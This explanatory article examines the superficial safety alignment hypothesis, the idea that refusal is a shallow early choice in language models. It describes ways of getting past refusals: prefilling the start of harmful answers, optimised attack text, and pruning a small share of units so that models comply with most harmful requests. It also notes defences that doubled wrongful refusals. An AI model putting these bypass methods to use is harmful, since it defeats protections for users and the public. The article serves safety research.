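# The superficial safety alignment hypothesis: is refusal a shallow yes-or-no choice in language models?

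## What does the hypothesis say, and where did it come from?

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, proposed the superficial safety alignment hypothesis (SSAH) in October 2024. They argue that a language model can already do what a harmful request asks, and that safety training teaches it only to choose between fulfilling the request and refusing it, along with a few stock ways of refusing. They also propose that a small number of the model's internal components control this choice. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), which are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026.

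### Background

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages, including a note on which day of the week 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

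That further training is mostly fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train an existing model on a smaller dataset, changing its weights. In instruction tuning, the dataset pairs requests with good answers, so the model learns to respond instead of merely continuing the text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety alignment is the part of this training that makes a model decline harmful requests while still answering others. These refusals usually use a stock phrase such as "I cannot fulfil your request". Later fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can weaken safety alignment.

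### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim took the name of their hypothesis, and much of the idea, from the older and broader superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to the SAH, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means turning a base model into a helpful assistant, and safety is one small part of that. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that if the SAH is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

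The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, one pair at a time, and either picked the better answer or judged that neither was significantly better. LIMA won or tied in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

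The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of comparisons. That is still a striking result for 1,000 examples. But people comparing open-ended answers side by side respond to style as well as substance, and the hypothesis predicts that a small dataset can teach style.

The paper also includes a small safety test. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples were toxic or malicious requests, each paired with a written full or partial refusal that explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when the intent was implicit. So thirteen examples taught the model something about refusing, but not enough to make it safe for a product.

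### The dispute over the older claim

Critics challenged what the SAH says about capability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of maths, coding, instruction-following and multi-step question-answering data. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. Over the range a power law describes, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so accuracy does not plateau.

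Their error analysis explains how LIMA could look so good. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the SAH predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's method, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%. They concluded that the SAH is "at best, an over-simplification".

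Lambert makes a related complaint, that Zhou and colleagues got important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but the gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and so score higher across a suite of tests, which Lambert does not consider superficial. The two sides disagree less than the tone suggests, since Lambert also thinks that post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) mainly draws out potential that the base model already has. But Lambert expects even this milder view to hold only for light post-training, because developers now use much more computing power on the later stages.

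The reply came from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They blame the quarrel on undefined words ("knowledge", "capabilities") and replace them with a quantity. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use those weights:

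C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program, P_θ is the same program with access to the model, and len(P) is its length in bits, including any training data, extra weights or prompt it stores. The SAH then becomes the claim that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any working program sets an upper bound on it. In the main example, a program of 151 kilobytes brings the base model Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, gets it to 72.2%.

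This definition answers Raghavendra and colleagues quite well. Because it includes the target score, a task can need only a short program to reach 78% but a very long one to reach 95%, so rising performance curves are compatible with superficial adaptation. It is a weaker answer to Lambert's point about computing power, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, and even a short program may take a lot of computing power to find. They also set no threshold for how short a program must be, which turns a yes-or-no hypothesis into a curve of length against performance. They tested maths, translation and instruction following, so their figures are not direct evidence about refusal.

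### From formats to refusals

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, avoid most of this argument by narrowing the subject to safety. They point out that the SAH is hard to test because a model that gets a maths problem wrong may lack the mathematics, or may have it and fail to lay out the steps. Harmful requests avoid this ambiguity, because a model that can fulfil one must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability. Whatever safety training changes afterwards must therefore be something else.

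The hypothesis is that safety alignment teaches an unsafe model that is capable of fulfilling malicious requests "the correct reasoning direction and a simple refusal mechanism with reserved options". Here "reasoning direction" means the model's internal inclination either to fulfil a malicious request or to refuse it, not the written-out reasoning of recent models. The "reserved options" are a handful of interchangeable refusal sentences, such as one citing safety guidelines and another citing ethical standards.

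Li and Kim list three differences from the SAH:

- Capability is assumed. The SAH makes a claim about where knowledge comes from, whereas the SSAH applies only to models that can already do the harmful thing.
- Refusals are standardised. General alignment has to satisfy a wide range of human preferences about answers, but a few fixed sentences will do for nearly every request that a model ought to decline.
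- The choice is binary. The model has to fulfil or refuse, which Li and Kim treat as a classification task with two classes.

Narrowing the hypothesis to safety helps defend it against the critics above, because their evidence concerns abilities that keep improving, and a refusal needs no new skill in chemistry or programming. But a model's ability to carry out a harmful request doesn't show that it can recognize the request as harmful. The ability to recognize harm may come partly from pretraining and partly from safety training, and the starting observation doesn't show how much comes from each. LIMA's trouble with implicit malice suggests that recognizing harm may be harder than refusing.

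The two researchers acknowledge that benchmark scores alone cannot prove the hypothesis, because no one can sample enough of a model's possible answers to establish how safety training has changed the whole distribution. They looked for signs of the yes-or-no choice inside the model instead.

The paper changed between its first posting in October 2024 and the March 2026 version, which Li and Kim presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR that April. They originally wrote that safety alignment "should teach" a model the right direction. In the conference abstract, reprinted with NC State's press release *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, they wrote that it "teaches" the model this direction, and they called the classification task "implicit" instead of "specialized". The later wording is better to test because it describes what current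 training does, not what good training should do. The university adds in the press release that current models make the decision at the beginning of the answer.

Some of the names for a model's units (the neurons and channels inside its layers) also changed. Li and Kim sort these units into four groups by what they contribute to. The first version had "exclusive" safety and utility units, which the conference abstract calls "safety critical" and "utility critical" units. The project page, Li and Kim's *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), keeps the older names. It also uses the abbreviation SAH for something new, a "Safety Alignment Hypothesis" under which training should make a model choose the right direction again at every step of its answer. Li and Kim remark that if this could be achieved, the word "superficial" might no longer be needed. They had already moved toward this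 idea in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), where they trace the superficiality to a common presumption that models can learn the safety decision implicitly.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

These papers use "superficial" and "shallow" to make different claims. Zhou and colleagues mean that alignment takes little data. Li and Kim's claim about components is that a small subset of a model's units, and so of its parameters, is enough to establish its safety behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses "shallow safety alignment" to describe training that changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer.

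None of these implies another. Full fine-tuning on a thousand examples can change every weight in a network. A change confined to a few neurons might take a lot of data to learn, and could affect the hundredth token of an answer as easily as the first. A change that shows only in the opening words might depend on weights throughout the model.

Later papers often blur the differences between the SAH, the early-token findings and the SSAH. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents them as a single perspective in which each supports the next. Vergara-Browne and colleagues are more careful. They separate arguments about using little data, few parameters (where they place Li and Kim) or prompting alone, and treat all three as ways of finding a short program. Their scheme does not include token depth.

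A study of Llama 2 shows how much the meanings of "superficial" can differ. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its choice of tokens, without any change to how it processes the text. To isolate it, they froze every layer of a base model except the last, the linear layer that converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and trained an adjustment to that layer so that its predictions matched the aligned chat model's as closely as possible. For comparison, they fine-tuned the base model on LIMA's examples. In the table, AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and attack success is the share that got past the model's refusals.

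| Llama 2 (7B / 13B) | Attack success on AdvBench | Maths accuracy | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% / 80% | 3.7% / 6.6% | 34% / 23% |
| Base model + LIMA examples | 84% / 82% | 5.8% / 11.4% | 42% / 51% |
| Base model + adjusted last layer | 0% / 0% | 14.0% / 22.6% | 66% / 55% |
| Aligned chat model | 0% / 0% | 23.0% / 32.4% | 68% / 71% |

The adjusted last layer matches full alignment on this safety test, but on average it recovers only 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. So when Chen and colleagues write that superficial knowledge is "not the whole story", they are talking about alignment in general, and the shortfall is in maths and truthfulness. Refusal was the most superficial thing they measured, which is roughly what Li and Kim would predict.

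In the LIMA row, by contrast, training on a small dataset made the 7B model more compliant with harmful requests than it had been with no alignment at all. LIMA's dataset has only thirteen refusals among a thousand mostly obliging answers, so this result doesn't establish whether small datasets built for safety work. It does show that a model can learn an assistant's manner from a few examples without learning to refuse as an assistant would.

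Chen and colleagues also found some overlap with the few-tokens meaning. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and the adjusted layer removed nearly all of the difference there but less of it in later tokens. Attaching the adjustment to a model that had lost its safety training restored 88% of the alignment effect without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test.

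The experiment cannot show where refusal begins in the chat model itself. The adjusted layer learned to copy that model's outputs, but it can produce them by a different mechanism. A change at the very end of the network is enough to imitate refusals to these requests, but the chat model's own refusals may still begin much earlier, in the neurons where Li and Kim looked for them.

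## Is refusal a yes-or-no choice made in the first few words?

Li and Kim tested for a yes-or-no choice by comparing a model's internal states before a refusal and before a compliant answer. Other researchers studied models' answers and found that safety training mostly changes how the answers begin. There is good evidence that the choice comes early but weaker evidence that refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, and OpenAI has since started training models to do something other than these two.

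### The probing experiment

Li and Kim fine-tuned each base model twice, once with safety examples in the data and once without. On AdvBench, the Llama-3-8B version trained without safety examples almost always complied, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6%, while the version trained with them almost always refused, with an ASR of 3.1%.

They then gave both models three versions of each harmful query: the query alone, the query followed by the opening of a refusal, and the query followed by the opening of a compliant answer. At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Li and Kim compared hidden states by their cosine distance, which for two states u and v is

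d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. If safety training inclines a model to refuse, the states for the query alone should resemble those for the refusal version. Without safety training, they should resemble those for the compliant version. Li and Kim found this pattern when they measured the distances over ten tokens and across the layers.

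They describe the result as necessary but not sufficient evidence for their hypothesis, and this caution is justified. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests is usually about to write a refusal when it reaches the end of such a request. Its hidden states might resemble those of the refusal version simply because similar words are coming next. The probe would then be detecting the upcoming output, which the ASR already showed, rather than a decision that causes it.

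Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give some reason to think refusal is a yes-or-no choice made in the first few words. They examined hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction. At the end of the prompt, the states clustered by whether the model would refuse or accept the request. Harmful requests that the model would accept were grouped with harmless ones that it would accept. So a state's closeness to the refusal cluster just before the answer begins indicates whether the model will refuse, but gives little evidence of how the model has judged the request.

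The probe also can't show whether a model tends towards a response somewhere in between, because it compares each query with only two openings and every query has to come out closer to one of them.

### Why the opening matters so much

Qi and colleagues approached the question from the output side, asking where in an answer a safety-trained model differs from its base model. At each position they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For position k it is

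D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and v stands for each token that could come next. Each π is the probability that the aligned or the base model gives that token. D_k is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

To measure how safety training affects a model's predictions on harmful text, Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards to answer the 330 harmful instructions in a test set called HEx-PHI. They then compared how aligned models and models with no safety training predicted the tokens in those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Several words into a harmful answer, they were close.

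Refusals are very uniform. On HEx-PHI, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore gave base models such an opening and let them continue. When the answer began "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. "I cannot" alone lowered base Llama 2's rate to 16.4%.

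A base model's training data contains many refusals, so the model can continue one and needs little safety training to write the body of a refusal. This fits Li and Kim's "simple refusal mechanism" well. But the researchers supplied the opening of each refusal, and only for harmful requests. A base model would presumably continue a refusal of a harmless request just as readily, so the experiment doesn't test the hard part, which is deciding when to refuse.

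A short calculation shows why a change to the opening can look like thorough safety. Split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the rest, h_>1. The probability that the model produces the whole answer is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁)

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training pushes the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it always completes the answer once given the first token. With less extreme factors of 0.001 and 0.9, the full answer has a probability of 0.0009, which rises to 0.9 if the first token is supplied to the model instead of sampled from it.

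Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't naturally write refusals that start with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, the reward depends on answers the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

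### Training a model to recover

If this diagnosis is right, teaching a model to refuse later in an answer should make its refusals harder to bypass. Qi and colleagues tested this by further fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples that each combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request. Otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in mid-sentence. They also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

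When the answer already began with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 42.1% to 57.0% before recovery training and 2.8% to 4.5% after it. The divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions, which suggests that the training worked as intended. The win rate on general instructions against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The improvement was less complete against attacks that add optimised text to the request. ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Shallow refusal explains much of the weakness to these attacks, but the model with deeper refusals still failed on nearly a fifth of requests.

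Recovery training also has a limited reach. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused in at most 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that such training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

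### Making the choice again

In their 2025 work on explicit safety signals, Li and Kim tried to build a model that chooses again whether to refuse as it writes its answer, as their extended hypothesis proposes. They argue that other training goals, such as tone and phrasing, dilute a safety decision that the model has learned only implicitly. As evidence, they found that a model's next-token predictions over the first 100 tokens became more spread out, and so less certain, as attacks became more elaborate. That could reflect uncertainty about safety, but unusual text might also make the predictions less certain.

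Their method adds a special token at the start of the input and trains the model to use it to classify the text as benign or malicious. The model repeats the classification as it answers. If it labels the request malicious at the outset, the system inserts the opening of a refusal, and the model then explains why it won't help. The system inserts the same opening mid-answer if the label turns malicious and stays so for a few consecutive checks. Checking often at first and then less often kept the extra computation below 0.2 additional tokens per generated token.

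Li and Kim trained Llama 2 7B on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious requests. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, ASR on AdvBench was only 1.15% when the model received the requests directly, but 92.7% when the answer already began compliantly. It would be hard to find a plainer case of shallow refusal. The explicit signal reduced the second figure to 0.4%, compared with 39.6% for Meta's own chat model. The method also did slightly better than recovery training on the test that Qi and colleagues had used:

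| ASR by number of harmful tokens already in the answer | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Chat model with recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B with explicit signal | 0.9% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

The differences between the last two rows are small, and Li and Kim took the results in the first two from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the models. Another weakness is that the safety classifier Llama3-Guard supplied labels for part of the training and also graded most of the results first. GPT-4 rechecked only the answers Llama3-Guard had flagged, so a harmful answer that the classifier missed would have counted as safe.

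Even so, the results are good evidence that a two-way classification, repeated often enough, can support robust refusals. They are weaker evidence that ordinary safety training produces such a classification, because the researchers built it in themselves.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining the model. Chat systems place a short marker before each of the assistant's turns, and safety-trained models have learned to begin their refusals right after it. They inserted this marker again in the middle of an answer, let the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stopped the answer if those tokens contained a refusal. After 500 harmful tokens, this raised Gemma 2's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the inserted marker, but more than 95% of the time with it,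 even after 500 tokens.

This is some of the best evidence that the model chooses whether to refuse at the start of its answer. The marker returns the model to that starting point, and it refuses again without any change to its weights.

A second version of the method skips the extra writing and uses a simple linear classifier, which Zhang and colleagues trained to detect harm from the hidden state at the inserted marker. It stopped 99.7% to 100% of the harmful Gemma 2 answers and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of cases on any of eight harmless test sets. The same kind of classifier did worse when it used the state at the last token the model wrote. However, a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled states may find information that the model never uses, so the refusals written after the marker are better evidence of the model's own choice.

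Zhang and colleagues also found a reason why one early choice may not be enough. Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of an answer, but at inserted markers they separated increasingly as the answer continued. When a request hides its purpose, some evidence of harm appears only after the model starts answering.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, instead have the model open with a written assessment and decision before each reply. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average safety in multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to between 90.4% and 92.9%, but roughly doubled its wrongful refusals on one test, from 10% to over 20%.

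### Recognising harm and refusing

Li and Kim's "classification task" could mean that a model classifies requests as harmful or harmless, or that it chooses between two kinds of answer. The distinction matters because Zhao and colleagues found that the two differ inside the model.

Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then wrongly refused or complied. Zhao and colleagues computed a "harmfulness direction" from the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters. They also used a "refusal direction", which captures whether the model is about to refuse. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request could make the model refuse it.

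To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Pushing its hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, since a direction that only pushed the model towards refusing should not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because "No" is a refusal-like word, so the refusal direction might favour it whatever the model's judgement. In a reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that this direction may simply elicit words of refusal, and they left open whether models represent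 declining as a concept.

Some attacks also seem to exploit the gap between harmfulness and refusal. For certain jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards), the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. *HARC* (2026) draws the same distinction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and proposes fine-tuning that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

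The model could still be making a binary choice of answer, just as a smoke alarm responds to varying amounts of smoke but either sounds or stays silent. But this evidence does count against treating refusal as one simple classification from request to response. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The response therefore looks simple and standardised, but recognising harm looks more varied, and the SSAH explains less about how models do that.

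### Answers between yes and no

OpenAI's change of training method challenges the word "binary" more directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, write that the company had traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They consider this a strong defence against openly malicious requests but an unreliable one when the intent is unclear. It works especially badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe while a detailed one would help someone do harm.

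OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a celebration or building explosives, and the question doesn't show which. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model can give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest, which is neither of the two options in Li and Kim's hypothesis.

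One defence of the SSAH is that Li and Kim proposed it in 2024 to describe refusal training as developers then practised it. Yuan and colleagues' account of OpenAI's older method supports them, since it describes developers teaching models a binary choice between refusing and complying. On this defence, however, the binary choice results from how developers trained their models at the time, and safety training need not produce it.

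Li and Kim's extension only partly closes the gap. If their classifier first labels a request benign, its later checks cover only the last ten or so tokens of the answer. Like OpenAI's newer training, it can therefore respond to the information the model provides, not just to what the user asked for. But it still has only two labels, and the model refuses when the label changes to malicious. Repeating the choice at every token would make refusal depend less on the opening words, but it wouldn't give the model a way to help with part of a request.

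## Does refusal depend on a few components?

Li and Kim expect refusal to depend on a few components because, if safety alignment teaches a model only a simple two-way classification, a small subset of its units should be enough to perform it. To find that subset, they scored every unit in a safety-trained model, sorted the units into four groups and removed one group at a time (pruning). They found that removing a few units easily breaks refusal, but this doesn't show that those units produce it.

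### Scoring and sorting the units

Each layer of a language model contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward module, which processes each token on its own. Li and Kim treat both as a pair of weight matrices with a row of units between them. The first matrix sets each unit's activation, a number that changes with the text, and the second passes the activations on to the rest of the model. The importance score of unit j is

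I_j = Var(x_j) × ‖w_j‖²

Here Var(x_j) is the variance of the unit's activation over a set of example texts, and ‖w_j‖² is the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. A unit scores highly if its activation varies a lot and its outgoing weights are large. Li and Kim also rescale the scores within each layer to compare units across the whole model.

They compute the score twice. The safety score I_S uses 420 harmful requests from AdvBench together with refusals that Llama 2 7B Chat wrote. The utility score I_U uses ordinary instructions and answers. The two scores determine a unit's group:

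- Redundant units have the smallest I_S + I_U.
- Safety-critical units have the largest I_S − I_U.
- Utility-critical units have the smallest I_S − I_U.
- Complex units are all the rest, and contribute to both safety and utility.

One sentence in the paper swaps the safety-critical and utility-critical ends of the ranking, but the appendix gives the order above. The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the rescaling:

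| Invented unit | Variance on safety / utility data | ‖w‖² | I_S | I_U | I_S + I_U | I_S − I_U | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 | +7 | Safety-critical |
| B | 1 / 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | −8 | Utility-critical |
| C | 1.5 / 1.75 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 | −1 | Complex |
| D | 2 / 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 | Redundant |

Unit D's activation varies more on the safety data than unit C's, but its outgoing weights are so small that this variation hardly affects the model's output. Unit C's safety score is nearly as high as unit A's, but unit C doesn't count as safety-critical because it matters just as much for ordinary requests. "Safety-critical" therefore means that a unit matters for refusals and for little else. Many units that aren't safety-critical may also matter for refusals.

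The score can also miss a unit that signals harm. All the requests in the safety data are harmful, so a unit that responded to every one with the same strength would have no variance and would score zero.

### Removing the units

Li and Kim chose the size of each group by first removing many units and then trying smaller numbers. They wanted the largest safety-critical group whose removal would weaken safety but leave utility roughly steady. The chosen group therefore has this effect partly because they selected for it. The existence of such a group and the amount of damage caused by removing it are more informative.

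They tested the pruned models on 100 other AdvBench requests, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Utility is the average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding.

| Model | Units removed | ASR with system prompt | ASR without | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | None | 3% | 18% | 58.3% |
| | Safety-critical (1.3%) | 19% | 84% | 56.9% |
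| | Utility-critical (13.3%) | 23% | 48% | 42.7% |
| | Redundant (14.8%) | 6% | 19% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 2% | 29% | 61.2% |
| | Safety-critical (1.4%) | 80% | 93% | 57.6% |
| | Utility-critical (6.8%) | 16% | 24% | 44.4% |
| | Redundant (6.6%) | 1% | 24% | 60.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | None | 12% | 17% | 66.2% |
| | Safety-critical (2%) | 34% | 91% | 63.3% |
| | Utility-critical (1.3%) | 17% | 23% | 40.1% |
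| | Redundant (13.4%) | 14% | 12% | 64.1% |

Without a system prompt, removing the safety-critical units (1.3% to 2% of all units) made all three models comply with most harmful requests and lowered their utility by 1.4 to 3.6 points. With a system prompt, Llama 2 still refused 81 of the 100 requests after the removal and Mistral refused 66, so most of their refusals in that setting did not depend on those units. Llama 3's refusals depended on them much more.

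Li and Kim counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, so nonsense would count too. This probably matters little for the safety-critical units, because the models still predicted ordinary text well without them. It could matter more for the utility-critical units. Removing those raised Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 180, so some of its apparent compliance may have been gibberish.

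The Mistral results also weaken the inference that a task is simple because it depends on few units. Removing 1.3% of the model's units, a smaller share than its safety-critical group, cut utility by 26 points. General ability is not a two-way classification, so removing a few units can break a behaviour that isn't simple.

The pruning results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen units. The redundant units are a weak substitute because Li and Kim selected them for being unimportant. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) includes a random control for a smaller model, Qwen3 4B. Removing 50 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The effect therefore depends on which neurons are removed, although the remaining 36% of the preference would still favour refusal on average.

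### Other estimates

Li and Kim built on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which pruned Llama 2's chat models. Wei and colleagues scored each weight by estimating how much worse the model would predict its own refusals if that weight were zero. They then removed the highest-scoring weights, except those that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. This removed under 3% of the model's weights and raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

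When Wei and colleagues skipped the exclusion step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy dropped to about 35%. Evidently, the model also needs many of the weights that matter most for refusal to do other tasks.

They also tried to locate safety by training a classifier on each attention head, one of several parts that work in parallel inside an attention module. For more than half of the heads, the classifier could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged safety less, for the same loss of utility, than removing the selected weights. Information about harm seems to be widespread in the network, even if refusal has a few weak points.

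Other researchers have used different methods:

- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons that were consistently important when a model handled harmful requests.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared neurons' activations before and after safety training.
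- Shen Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a block of neighbouring "safety layers".

| Study | What the researchers counted | How they chose it | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Individual weights | Effect on refusals, excluding weights important for utility | About 3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Ranks (independent directions within a weight matrix) | Importance for refusals, excluding directions important for utility | About 2.5% |
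| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Neurons | Change in a layer's output without the neuron | Under 1% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Feedforward neurons | Change in activation after safety training | About 5% |
| Shen Li and colleagues | Neighbouring layers | Effect of scaling the layers on wrongful refusals | Layers 6–14 of Llama 2 7B Chat, about 28% of parameters |
| Li and Kim | Neurons and channels | Safety score minus utility score | 1.3% to 2% |

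These percentages are not comparable. Removing one neuron removes a whole row or column of a weight matrix, which can contain thousands of weights. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row, so their 3% could be spread over nearly every neuron in the model.

The researchers also had different aims. Li and Kim write that they looked for the largest set of neurons they could remove without reducing utility, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest set whose removal would noticeably damage safety. Chen, Wang and colleagues wanted a set large enough to restore safe behaviour. These aims would produce different numbers even with identical models.

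Which parts a search finds also depends on the test requests. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated each of four such searches with ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of parts found in all ten results divided by the number found in any of them. For most models and methods, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. When they excluded parts that also mattered for utility, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for weights and neurons. They could not reproduce the safety-layer result.

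This measure is strict because a neuron missing from just one search counts against the overlap, and ten random selections would share almost no neurons. The results suggest a shared core of neurons without a clear boundary. Li, Su and colleagues did not test Li and Kim's units, but Li and Kim used only AdvBench to find them, so part of the 1.3% may be specific to the kind of request in AdvBench.

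### Are the units enough to produce refusals?

If pruning certain units makes a model stop refusing, then refusal relies on those units, but they may not be enough to produce it. Li and Kim make this distinction when they discuss their pruning results, describing safety alignment as "relying on (not constructed by)" a subset of units. But in their introduction they call a small number of components "sufficient to achieve robust safety performance", which pruning cannot establish.

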